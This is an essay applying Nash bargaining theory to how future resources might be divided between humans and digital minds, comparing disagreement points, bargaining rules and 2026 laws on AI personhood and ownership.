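# The disagreement point in bargaining over resources between humans and digital minds

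## What a disagreement point is and why this division needs one

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party would get, in its own valuation, if the parties failed to agree. It matters for a question about the long-run future: how much of the available resources should go to humans, and how much to digital minds, meaning minds run on computer hardware whose interests matter morally, or would if they existed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies:

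- (A) all resources to humans;
- (B) all resources to super-beneficiaries;
- (C) 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

A super-beneficiary is a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. Digital minds could qualify in several ways. Software can be copied quickly, hardware may come to cost far less to run than a human body, and a mind on a fast enough machine could experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

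Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total well-being, and by that standard Shulman and Bostrom put policy C at about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human standpoint, they think C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because the total could be so large. If digital minds made the world a million times richer than it is today, 0.01% of the total would still be a hundred times everything that exists now. The 90% figure is a judgment and doesn't rest on a worked-out measure of human welfare, but it is hard to dispute that a share that size would cover most of what people want for themselves.

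C is a good compromise, but it is one of many on a continuum. Raising the human share from 0.01% to 1% lowers the total utilitarian score only to 99% and leaves humans somewhat better off. Both policies score very well by both standards, but the two sides rank them in opposite orders. Shulman and Bostrom argue for C on the grounds that it seems attractive to make A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C. If the alternative is a fair coin toss between A and B, and each side counts the other's favourite as worth nothing, a total utilitarian prefers any policy that leaves digital minds more than half of the resources. Humans prefer any share that gives them more than half the value of A, which 0.01% easily does. Both sides therefore prefer any human share from below 0.01% up to nearly 50% to the coin toss.

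### The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible outcomes and a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Each outcome is written as a pair of numbers for how good each side judges it to be. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes where neither side can gain without the other losing, and policies A, B and C all lie on it. The disagreement point usually lies below the frontier, since a failure to agree wastes something, and the parties bargain over the gap.

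The standard solution comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each of whom fully knows the other's preferences and cannot affect the other's well-being without consent. In his example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, together worth 12 to him. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, together worth 6 to him. If they fail to trade, each keeps what he has, so the disagreement point is (12, 6). In Nash's solution, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then has goods worth 24 to him and Jack has goods worth 11 to him, so they gain 12 and 5 over the disagreement point. No other swap gives a larger product of gains.

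The general version allows the sides unequal weight. Write u and v for the value of an outcome to the human side and the digital side, and u₀ and v₀ for what each gets at the disagreement point. The weighted Nash solution is the feasible outcome, no worse than the disagreement point for either side, that maximises

(u − u₀)^w × (v − v₀)^(1 − w)

where w, the bargaining weight of the human side, lies between 0 and 1.

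Suppose a human side and a digital side are dividing 100 units of resources, and both have linear values, so each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. Without a deal, the human side would get 20 units, the digital side would get 40, and the remaining 40 would be wasted. If a deal gives the human side x units, the gains are x − 20 for the human side and 60 − x for the digital side. The weighted product of these gains is largest when they are in the ratio w to 1 − w, where w is the human side's bargaining weight. Each side therefore receives its fallback plus its weighted part of the 40 units that agreement saves. With equal weights, the human side gets 40 units, so the human share h, the fraction of all resources that the bargain assigns to humans, is 0.4. If w is one quarter, h is 0.3.

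Why multiply the gains, when one could add them? Nash derived the product from conditions that Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out as four axioms:

- Rescaling a party's utilities makes no difference (scale invariance).
- No feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other (Pareto optimality).
- Parties in identical positions get identical results (symmetry).
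- Removing an outcome that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice as it was (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

To prove this, take the outcome with the largest product of gains and choose units so that each side gains 1. No feasible outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because the parties could agree to a lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) that gives a larger product. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one edge on the line where the gains sum to 2. Within that square, symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Since that point was also in the original set, the independence axiom makes it the solution there too. Dropping the symmetry axiom allows unequal weights.

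Because the Nash solution is scale invariant, digital minds would not get a larger share just by drawing more well-being from each unit of resources. Suppose they draw a thousand times more than humans do. Multiplying all their utilities by a thousand multiplies the Nash product of every candidate outcome by the same constant, so the winning outcome doesn't change. The efficiency that makes super-beneficiaries so important to a total utilitarian therefore gives them no advantage in a Nash bargain. Shulman and Bostrom think that under bargaining approaches generally, super-beneficiaries would not dominate beyond their bargaining power, but worry that such an approach comes close to letting might make right. The division still depends on the shape of the frontier, the weights and the disagreement point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*,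 showed that Nash's result still follows if the axiom of Pareto optimality is replaced with one of individual rationality, which ties the solution directly to the fallback.

The shape of the frontier alone can make one option win across a wide range of weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a case with three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two parties, and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The middle option wins for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Shulman and Bostrom's policies have a more extreme version of this shape. If the human score for C is exactly 90%, and each side's favourite is again worth nothing to the other, C beats A, B and every lottery among the three for any human weight from about 0.0001 to 0.9. This result depends on having only three policies to choose from. If every human share between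 0 and 1 is available, C has close neighbours that are slightly better for one side and slightly worse for the other, and the choice among them depends on the weights and the disagreement point.

### A forecast between populations, a stipulation between moral views

This mathematics fits two different bargains. In the first, the parties are the human and digital populations, each with some power to help or hurt the other. In the second, the parties are moral views, and a single decision-maker is uncertain which of them is right.

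When the bargainers are populations, the disagreement point is partly a forecast. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats humans and AI as two such populations. Humans affect the AI through the labour and chips they supply and the harm they can do to it, while the AI affects humans through what it produces and the resources it consumes. On that account, the disagreement point reflects what each party can do to the other, and the theory does not tie it to what either had before they met. This differs greatly from the case of Bill and Jack, who can only refuse to trade with each other.

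Such a forecast can draw on evidence, because who controls the power supply and who would win a fight are matters of fact, even if they are hard to know in advance. But "no agreement" can mean more than one thing. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two models in which parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other, because the talks might collapse. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcomes of both models approach the Nash solution, provided the modeller picks the proper disagreement point for each. It seems natural that an impatient party compares a deal with what it has while the talks continue, and that a party afraid of collapse compares it with what the collapse would bring. For humans and digital minds, these two disagreement points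 could differ enormously if continued talks meant an uneasy standoff and collapse meant war.

The disagreement point between populations is only partly a matter of prediction, because even a perfect forecast of a fight would leave open the moral question of whether the winner deserves more. Someone designing institutions may know which side would win and still deny that it deserves more for winning.

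The bargain between moral views grew out of the moral parliament. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) credits the idea to Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. A person unsure about ethics should act as an imagined parliament would decide. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The delegates negotiate, then vote. If a person had 30% credence in a view that favours humans and 70% in total utilitarianism, then of 100 delegates, 30 would represent the first view and 70 the second.

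The parliament has a disagreement point whether or not anyone names it, because the voting rule supplies one. Under simple majority rule the 70 utilitarian delegates have no need to deal with anyone. Newberry and Ord prefer a rule under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If the delegates strike no deals, each votes for the favourite of the theory behind it, and the fallback is a lottery with 30% and 70% chances. The utilitarians now have a reason to offer something. (Newberry and Ord add a twist: the delegates bargain as if the lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes then wins outright.)

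Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep the bargaining without the voting, using the Nash solution as the rule and credences as the weights. They acknowledge that moral theories bargain only metaphorically. A theory cannot fight or leave a negotiation, and they see no obvious fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree. The person using the model therefore has to choose a disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge that choice by whether the resulting method handles moral uncertainty well.

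That test risks circularity, because someone who picks a baseline for giving humans a comfortable share cannot then cite the bargain as an argument for that share. The test is safer when it relies on general requirements that one could accept before seeing any particular division. It is also unsettled whether the bargaining approach as a whole is worth having. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged it inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages how strongly each moral theory favours an option, weighted by credence in that theory. In the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the comparison with one version of that rule an open question.

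The two kinds of bargain are easy to confuse. Shulman and Bostrom recommend compromise as a hedge against moral error, as a reflection of moral pluralism, for game-theoretic reasons, and as realpolitik. All four reasons favour C over A and B. But the baseline should be built from credences if the compromise is a hedge against error, and from power if it is realpolitik, and we have no reason to expect these two baselines to give humans the same share.

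### The candidate baselines

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three disagreement points. The anti-utopia point gives each side the worst result it could get from the available options. The two worst results may come from different options, so the point need not be an outcome that could actually happen. The random dictator point is a lottery that gives each view its favourite outcome with a probability equal to the credence in that view. An exogenous point does not depend on the values of the available options. Examples are doing nothing and doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

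The anti-utopia point combines each party's worst result, taken either from all options or only from those on the Pareto frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the difference with a grant-maker who has three serious applications and then receives a fourth, to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. It scores −50 on one of the two moral theories being considered and 0 on the other. Nobody would fund it, and its arrival should not change the choice among the other three. But if every option counts, it lowers the anti-utopia point and can change the outcome, which is a reason to count only options on the frontier. Similarly, a future of mass suffering that neither humans nor digital minds would choose should not change the human share merely because it is possible.

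Applied to the division between humans and digital minds, these suggestions correspond roughly to four baselines.

| Baseline | What happens without agreement | Nearest suggestion in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of resources | Humans keep what they hold and decide what, if anything, digital minds receive | Exogenous point (doing nothing) |
| Credence-weighted lottery | One view gets its favourite outcome, with a probability equal to the credence in it | Random dictator point |
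| Conflict or mutual destruction | Each side gets what a fight would leave it | Anti-utopia point, if destruction counts among the options |
| No force and no unjust holdings | Each side gets what it would have without coercion or wrongful acquisition | Exogenous point, set by a moral standard |

The match is loosest between conflict and the anti-utopia point. War is a single event that one side may survive in good shape, while the anti-utopia point assigns both sides their worst result at once.

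Kaczmarek and colleagues add a candidate disagreement point that is missing from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's list. They give each theory a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in it, and if there is no deal, each theory's representative uses that share as the theory recommends. Because credence already sets the baseline, they can leave the exponents in Nash's formula equal. A side with linear values would be indifferent between owning 10% of everything and having a 10% chance of owning it all, but a side with satiable values, such as humans who would be nearly content with 0.01% of the future, would much rather own the 10%.

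## How far the baseline moves the human share

We can compare the candidate baselines numerically using a single model. Resources total 1, of which the human side gets a share h and the digital side gets 1 − h. The digital side has linear values, so its payoff is 1 − h. The human side's payoff is h^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each side therefore values owning everything at 1. At α = 1, human values are also linear. As α falls toward 0, even a small share gives humans most of the value they would get from owning everything.

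The disagreement payoffs d_H and d_D are what the human side and the digital side would get without an agreement, each measured by its own valuation. They do not describe what the two sides have today. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also divides one unit of resources by a weighted Nash solution, and in its model humans can lose part of what they had before AI if bargaining fails.

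### The formula for linear values

Maximising the weighted product of gains is the same as maximising the weighted sum of their logarithms, a form that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use to explain how the Nash solution behaves. With α = 1, the quantity to maximise is

w log(h − d_H) + (1 − w) log(1 − h − d_D)

Giving the human side slightly more raises the first term at the rate w/(h − d_H) and lowers the second at the rate (1 − w)/(1 − h − d_D). At the best division the two rates are equal, and solving for h gives

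h = d_H + w(1 − d_H − d_D)

The human side would refuse any share below d_H, and the digital side would refuse any division that gives humans more than 1 − d_D. The human share therefore falls between d_H and 1 − d_D, and the weight w determines where in that range. If d_H and d_D add up to 1, disagreement would waste nothing, so only one division is acceptable to both sides and the weight has no effect.

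Raising d_H by 0.01 raises h by (1 − w) × 0.01, and raising d_D by 0.01 lowers h by w × 0.01. With equal weights, each side keeps half of any improvement in its own fallback. With a human weight of 0.1, humans would keep nine tenths of an improvement in theirs. The side with less weight gains more from a better fallback because it receives a smaller share of the surplus.

If neither disagreement payoff is negative and both sides have some bargaining weight, the human share h is 0 only when the digital side would have everything without a deal, and 1 only when the human side would. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the case where h is 0 corresponds to an AI that needs nothing from humans, loses nothing if bargaining fails, and doesn't care about them.

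Negative payoffs make a human share of 0 or 1 easier to reach. A side's payoff is below zero if failure would leave it worse off than peacefully owning nothing, as a war could. With equal weights the formula becomes h = (1 + d_H − d_D)/2, so the human share is 0 whenever d_D exceeds d_H by 1 or more. If failure would be worth −0.8 to humans and 0.2 to digital minds, humans would accept a deal that gave them nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the general result that, for two options and lotteries between them, if the ideal point lies beyond the end of the available range, the Nash solution is the option at that end.

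They also show that when each side's fallback is the worse of the two options for it, the Nash solution matches a lottery in which each side's chance of getting its preferred option equals its weight. Here that means d_H = d_D = 0, and the human share h equals the human weight w.

### Adding satiable human values

For α below 1 the same reasoning gives a condition that usually needs a computer to solve:

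wα h^(α − 1) / (h^α − d_H) = (1 − w) / (1 − h − d_D)

If humans would keep a share r without a deal, then d_H is r^α. At α = 1/2, a quarter of the resources gives humans half of the attainable value. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 0.01% of resources may give humans 90% of what they could get from everything. Solving 0.0001^α = 0.9 gives α ≈ 0.0114. With this α, 1% of resources gives humans about 95% of the attainable value, and 25% gives them about 98%.

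The human shares below assume equal weights, w = 0.5.

| What happens without a deal | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | α ≈ 0.0114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides get nothing | 50% | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| Even lottery: each side has a 50% chance of everything | 50% | 36.9% | 1.2% |
| Humans keep 1% and the rest lies unused | 50.5% | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| Humans keep 25% and the rest lies unused | 62.5% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
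| Humans keep everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every row but the last, satiable values lower the human share. When both sides start from nothing, for example, a small share gives humans most of their possible gain, and each further unit raises the product more if it goes to the digital minds. A lower share isn't necessarily bad for humans. At α ≈ 0.0114, they receive 1.1% of the resources, which gives them 95% of the maximum value and is over a hundred times the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

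The even lottery barely helps humans in the last column, although it gives them half of the attainable value on average. On this curve, a 50% chance of everything is worth the same to them as a guaranteed share of about 5 × 10⁻²⁷. At α = 1/2, the lottery is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 25%. But the human share is 36.9% under the lottery and 58.9% when humans actually keep 25%, because the lottery also gives the digital side a fallback of 0.5.

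### Why keeping 1% can be worth 24%

At α ≈ 0.0114, a fallback of 1% raises the human share from 1.1% to 24.2%. With linear values, the same fallback raises it by half a percentage point.

The Nash solution compares proportional changes in each side's gain over its fallback. Suppose both sides would get nothing without a deal. Raising the human share from 1.1% to 24.2% then increases human value from 0.950 to 0.984, so the human gain grows by less than 4%. The digital gain shrinks by 23%, so the move substantially lowers the product of the two gains, which the Nash solution maximizes.

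If humans instead keep 1% without a deal, that share is worth 0.949 to them. A share of 1.1% improves on that by only 0.0013, while a share of 24.2% improves on it by 0.035, about 26 times as much. The digital side still loses 23% of its gain when the human share rises from 1.1% to 24.2%, but the product of the two sides' gains is now about 20 times as large. Humans are nearly content without a deal, so they have almost no reason to accept a small offer and can hold out for much more.

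Even a tiny fallback greatly raises the human share. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives humans 0.01%. If humans were guaranteed that much without a deal and the rest would lie unused, the bargain would give them about 12.7%, more than a thousand times as much. Changing the bargaining weight has much less effect. With no fallback, a human weight of 0.9 gives humans only about 9%, and matching the 24% they get with a 1% fallback would take a weight of about 0.97.

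Both results hold only if the rest of the resources would go unused without an agreement. If humans would keep 1% and digital minds would use the other 99%, nothing would be wasted, and humans stay at 1%. If humans would keep 1%, digital minds would have half, and the other 49% would go to waste, humans get about 14%. The human share therefore depends both on what humans would hold without an agreement and on who, if anyone, would use the rest.

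The 24% share would barely change even if the estimate behind it changed a lot. If 0.01% of resources gave humans 99% of the attainable value, α would be about 0.0011. The human share from a baseline of nothing would fall to about 0.1%, but a fallback of 1% would still give humans about 24%. As α approaches zero, human values become effectively logarithmic in the bargain, so each doubling of the human share adds the same value. The total at stake for humans shrinks, but the relative sizes of their gains from different shares stay the same, and the Nash solution depends only on those relative sizes.

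The shape of the curve matters far more. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* calculates human value as 1 − e^(−sh), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. This curve can also give humans 90% of the attainable value from 0.01% of resources, if s is about 23,000. But it flattens much faster after that point, and the bargain changes completely:

| What happens without a deal | Power curve, h^α | Exponential curve, 1 − e^(−sh) |
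|---|---|---|
| Both sides get nothing | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Humans keep 1% and the rest lies unused | 24.2% | 1.04% |
| Humans keep 25% and the rest lies unused | 55.7% | 25.04% |

On the exponential curve, humans get their fallback plus about 0.04%. They are even more content without a deal than on the power curve. They still capture nearly all of the improvement they could want, but that improvement takes very few resources. Being content with the fallback gives a side bargaining power, but the side gets a large share only if it still wants something that takes a lot of resources.

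Shulman and Bostrom's estimate gives only one point on the curve, so it doesn't determine the curve's shape. The exponential curve suits people whose wants run out, and the power curve suits people who always have some use for more. Mixing the exponential curve with a linear one can produce an even larger jump than the power curve does. If 99% of human value follows the exponential curve and the remaining 1% rises linearly with the human share, perhaps because a few people hope to settle distant galaxies, humans still get about 0.04% from a baseline of nothing. With a baseline of 1%, their other wants are already met, so only the linear part is left to bargain over, and they get 50.5%. At least some people seem likely to have open-ended ambitions, so the exponential figures are probably too low for a human side that bargains as one. But the 24% is the result of one plausible curve among several.

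### Being happy with the default

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the general principle that the less a party would gain from a deal, the more bargaining power it has. The same effect appeared in a software version of the moral parliament that Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller developed at the research organisation Rethink Priorities (*A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*). According to a comment by Shiller, the tool's Nash bargains were very sensitive to the choice of default (*All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*). Anyone happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power, and with plausible defaults, true bargains can be rare.

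Shiller was responding to John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), a proposal to align advanced AI with a process that takes into account every person's values and how strongly they hold them. One default Shiller considers is no future at all. Anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new beings into existence, would already have what they want, so it would be hard to find any bargain they would accept. Humans who would keep everything without a deal are in the same position.

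Shiller also gives a numerical example with two worldviews and two options. One worldview cares about the suffering of all other people, in proportion to how much of it there is. The other has a local focus and doesn't care about immense suffering elsewhere. The gains depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Option A: gains of the two views | Product | Option B: gains of the two views | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
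| Status quo | 2 and 10 | 20 | 4 and 6 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

Option B wins when the baseline is the status quo, and option A wins when it is the worst outcome, even though the options themselves are the same. Moving the baseline to the worst outcome favors the local view because that outcome is only 2 units below the status quo for the local view, but 10,000 units below it for the view that cares about everyone. Measured from the status quo, switching from A to B doubles the gain of the view that cares about everyone and reduces the local view's gain by 40%. Measured from the worst outcome, the same switch increases the first gain by only 0.02% and reduces the local view's gain by a third.

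The outcome can flip from B to A even if the baseline isn't catastrophic. If the local view's baseline stays at the status quo, lowering the other view's baseline by 1 unit produces a tie, and lowering it further makes A win. If the parties can agree on lotteries, the two baselines still give different results. The status quo baseline leads to a 75% chance of B and a 25% chance of A, while the worst-outcome baseline leads to A for certain.

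Attitudes to risk can also make one side happier with the default. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) gives an example in which two players bargain over who gets a dollar that can't be split, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. Standard solutions give the more risk-averse player a larger chance of the dollar. That player minds disagreement less, because every possible deal is a gamble and the 25 cents are safe.

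The linear formula can quantify this, since the players are in effect dividing the probability of winning. If one player has linear values and the other, more cautious player has α = 1/2, the 25 cents are worth 0.25 to the first and 0.5 to the second. With equal weights, the cautious player wins the dollar with a probability of 62.5%. When humans and digital minds divide resources, by contrast, the deals are usually safe and disagreement may be a gamble. Satiable humans therefore do well if the fallback is safe and badly if it is a lottery.

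### What depends on Nash's rule

The Nash solution is scale invariant, so a side with very little left to gain counts for as much as a side with everything to gain. On the power curve, humans with a fallback of 1% have only about 5% of their attainable value still at stake. Someone who thinks small stakes should count for less will see the 24% as an artefact of the Nash solution.

Three other rules help separate the effect of the rule from that of the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without pushing the other below its fallback. The egalitarian solution gives both sides equal gains. A utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the two sides' values and uses the baseline only as a minimum for each side. The figures below use α ≈ 0.0114 and equal weights, and set the value of all the resources to 1 for each side.

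| Rule | Both sides get nothing | Humans keep 1%, rest unused | Humans keep 25%, rest unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.1% | 24.2% | 55.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.7% | 28.5% | 56.3% |
| Egalitarian | 3.7% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| Utilitarian | 1.1% | 1.1% | 25% |

The jump is even larger under the egalitarian rule than under Nash, because humans who keep 1% can gain at most about 0.05 and the digital side cannot gain more than that. There is no jump under the utilitarian rule because it does not measure gains from the baseline.

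The rules also respond differently to the efficiency of digital minds. Suppose that all the resources are worth a thousand times as much to digital minds as to humans, and that both sides would get nothing without a deal. The human share stays the same under Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash. It falls to about 0.001% under the utilitarian rule and rises to about 99.9% under the egalitarian rule, since humans need almost everything to match even a small digital gain. Because Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash ignore the units in which each side's gains are measured, they protect humans from the utilitarian result and digital minds from the egalitarian one. But they can also give one side's last trivial wish as much weight as the other's survival.

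The direction of the baseline's effect is much less controversial than its size. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied what happens when one party's disagreement payoff rises while the feasible outcomes and the other parties' fallbacks stay the same. Bossert lists the best-known solutions (Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian) among those that Thomson proved move in that party's favour. Thomson also found that other parties can gain too. This matters only if the humans or the digital minds split into factions, because with two parties on the Pareto frontier, one side's gain is the other's loss. If they do split, a better fallback for one human faction might also help a digital faction.

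The 24% also depends on treating the fallback as a disagreement point, meaning what humans live on during a standoff. Van Damme and Lang point to the outside option principle of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, under which an option that a party could not credibly take has no effect on the bargain. Suppose that neither side gets anything while talks continue, but humans can walk away at any time with 1%. The bargain would give them 1.1% anyway, so they would never leave, and being able to leave would not raise their share. If they could walk away with 25%, the digital side would only have to match it, so humans would get 25%. These shares of 1.1% and 25% are the same as under the utilitarian rule, and far below the 24.2% and 55.7% that humans would get if the fallback were a disagreement point.

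Finally, the sides have to know each other's fallbacks. One person weighing moral views has this information, but two populations could easily lack it. Van Damme and Lang study bargains in which the value of each possible deal is common knowledge but the value of each side's fallback is private. If a better fallback led to a better deal, each side would have a reason to exaggerate its own. They prove that when the fallback values are statistically independent, no procedure that always reaches an efficient deal can let a side's expected payoff depend on its own fallback. If the Pareto frontier is a straight line, the result also holds for correlated fallback values, provided that every combination of them is possible.

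The sides would then have to ignore differences in their fallbacks or accept that some bargains will fail. Humans could probably prove that they would keep 1% of the resources. It would be harder to prove that they would be nearly content with it, and the increase from 1.1% to 24% depends on that contentment.

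## Taking human control of resources as the baseline

Humans and their institutions control nearly everything that anyone controls today, so the status quo is an obvious candidate for the disagreement point. But it can mean at least three things:

- universal ownership: humans own everything reachable, including galaxies that nobody has visited;
- present holdings: humans keep what they now hold, and the rest lies unused;
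- the present course: humans go on creating digital minds and using them as property.

An example with linear values and equal weights shows the differences. Suppose that present holdings come to 25% of all resources. Suppose also that, on the present course, humans would hold only 10% without the labour of digital minds but hold 25% with it, and that the digital minds' lives are bad enough to count as −0.2 for their side. That payoff is as far below peacefully owning nothing as owning a fifth of all resources is above it.

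| Reading of the status quo | Human fallback | Digital fallback | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ownership | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Present holdings | 0.25 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Present course | 0.25 | −0.2 | 72.5% |

A 25% share is far more than humans control today. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and the Sun is one star among many billions. If only the Sun's output were being divided, and humans held just the part that reaches Earth, they would get almost exactly 50% under linear values, about the same as if they held nothing. Under the power curve fitted to Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, they would get about 5.6%, compared with 1.1% from a baseline of nothing. This extrapolates the curve far below the one point used to fit it, so it is only a rough indication that very small holdings could matter.

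### Owning everything and wanting to give

If humans own all resources at the baseline, they already have their best available outcome and digital minds have nothing to offer them, so humans would accept only a 100% share.

This changes if humans care about digital minds. Suppose they put a weight of 0.9 on their own use of resources, valued on the power curve, and 0.1 on what the digital side gets. Left to themselves, they would keep about 10% and give away the rest, because beyond that point they would value an extra unit more if it went to the digital side. On this curve, they would give something away at any weight on the digital side above about 1.1%. With linear values, they would keep everything unless they cared more about the digital side than about themselves.

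The transfer described so far is a gift whose size humans set alone. It becomes a bargain only if it needs both sides' agreement, perhaps because digital minds must first accept the rules that come with it. If humans would otherwise keep everything, the Nash solution leaves humans about 6% of the resources. Both sides prefer that to no deal, but it is less than the 10% humans would have chosen to keep.

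Shulman and Bostrom object that a bargaining approach gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power. The objection is especially serious when human control is the baseline, because how much digital minds receive then depends almost entirely on how much humans care about them, and the model takes that level of care as given.

### Who can own property in 2026

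In American law, an owner must be a person, a government or an organisation with legal standing, such as a company. No state appears to recognise an AI system as an owner in its own right, and several have passed laws against treating one as a person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in Tennessee's code now excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) also counts at least four states that prohibit AI personhood.

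These laws rule out ownership indirectly, by denying AI systems the legal status that an owner needs. Ohio's House Bill 469 would explicitly forbid AI systems to own property, marry or hold a leadership position in a business, according to the official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). Fox News describes a Missouri bill with a similar ban on ownership. Both bills were still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on it after 21 April.

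An AI system can still control property that it doesn't own. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that sets prices, chooses stock and hires employees for a shop in San Francisco. Delaware may go further and create a new kind of company with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) explains that such a company could hold and sell property at the agent's direction. Each company would have a single member, either a person or an organisation, with a duty to keep it adequately funded. The companies would operate only in a supervised 30-month trial. As of 19 November 2026, the proposal was a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature.

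Digital minds therefore own nothing in law, and under Delaware's proposal the company would be the owner, not the AI agent. But a side's fallback is what it would actually get without an agreement, which can differ from what it legally owns. If AI agents came to run most companies, humans could keep the title to vast resources but lose much of their say over how to use them. Hoel and Aguirre fear something like this, because they see machine-only corporations as part of a slippery slope that ends with humans losing power. They want natural persons to keep control of AI systems.

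The existing bans on legal personhood for AI are weak evidence about what humans and digital minds deserve, because the sponsors in Oklahoma and Washington State were not trying to settle how the two should divide future resources. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI. The Washington legislator proposed a ban after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, and listed AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

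Another problem with letting law set the baseline at all is that human legislatures write it, so one party to the bargain would be writing both sides' fallbacks. If humans expected present law to serve as the disagreement point, they would have a reason to pass more bans before talks began. The Regulatory Review criticises the bans on related grounds, because none of them expires or requires lawmakers to reconsider it as the science develops.

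### Why present holders might insist on it

One argument for using present holdings as the baseline is that people can check them. Deeds, accounts and company registers record who owns what, whereas credences are private and nobody can observe the outcome of a hypothetical war. It is harder to verify how content humans would be with their holdings.

This baseline also makes agreement rational for the current owners, who have to consent. Suppose humans hold 25% of resources and value them on the power curve. If the negotiators measure gains from zero, the Nash solution gives humans 1.1%. Humans would refuse, and only force could make them comply. If the negotiators instead measure gains from what humans already hold, the Nash solution can never leave humans worse off.

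Some moral theories support the same protection directly. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which judge acts by more than their results, often let people choose whether to give away their own possessions but forbid them to redistribute other people's. Shulman and Bostrom themselves think preserving human property rights could be a defensible practical compromise that respects moral uncertainty and reduces conflict, even if it isn't ideal in theory. They compare it with the common view that a society may protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

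Without such protection, familiar egalitarian rules could leave humans with very little. If digital minds multiply rapidly and have an equal claim to a universal basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent the money where it did the most good, it might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Equal votes would cause a similar problem, because a large majority of digital minds could rewrite the property system.

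However, the guarantee only covers humans as a whole, so some could lose while others gained more. Guaranteeing property also does little for people who live on their wages. Shulman and Bostrom describe how competition from cheap digital minds could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to keep a human alive. Someone with no land or shares could then lose nearly everything even if the baseline were respected.

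Shulman and Bostrom add that the arrangement would be easier to justify if the digital minds endorsed it. But designers might build in that endorsement, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would be wrong in the way that genetically engineering a child's loyalties might be. They see two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect, and they may be able to do it without causing the inner conflict that an engineered human might suffer. These differences bear on whether it is permissible to shape such minds, but they don't make the endorsement good evidence that the terms are fair, since the same designers could have built in endorsement of worse terms.

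### Unclaimed space and first arrival

The argument for protecting existing possessions does not support human ownership of everything reachable, because nobody possesses the distant galaxies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating territory even on the Moon. A baseline that counts everything reachable as human property assumes the outcome that the bargain was supposed to determine.

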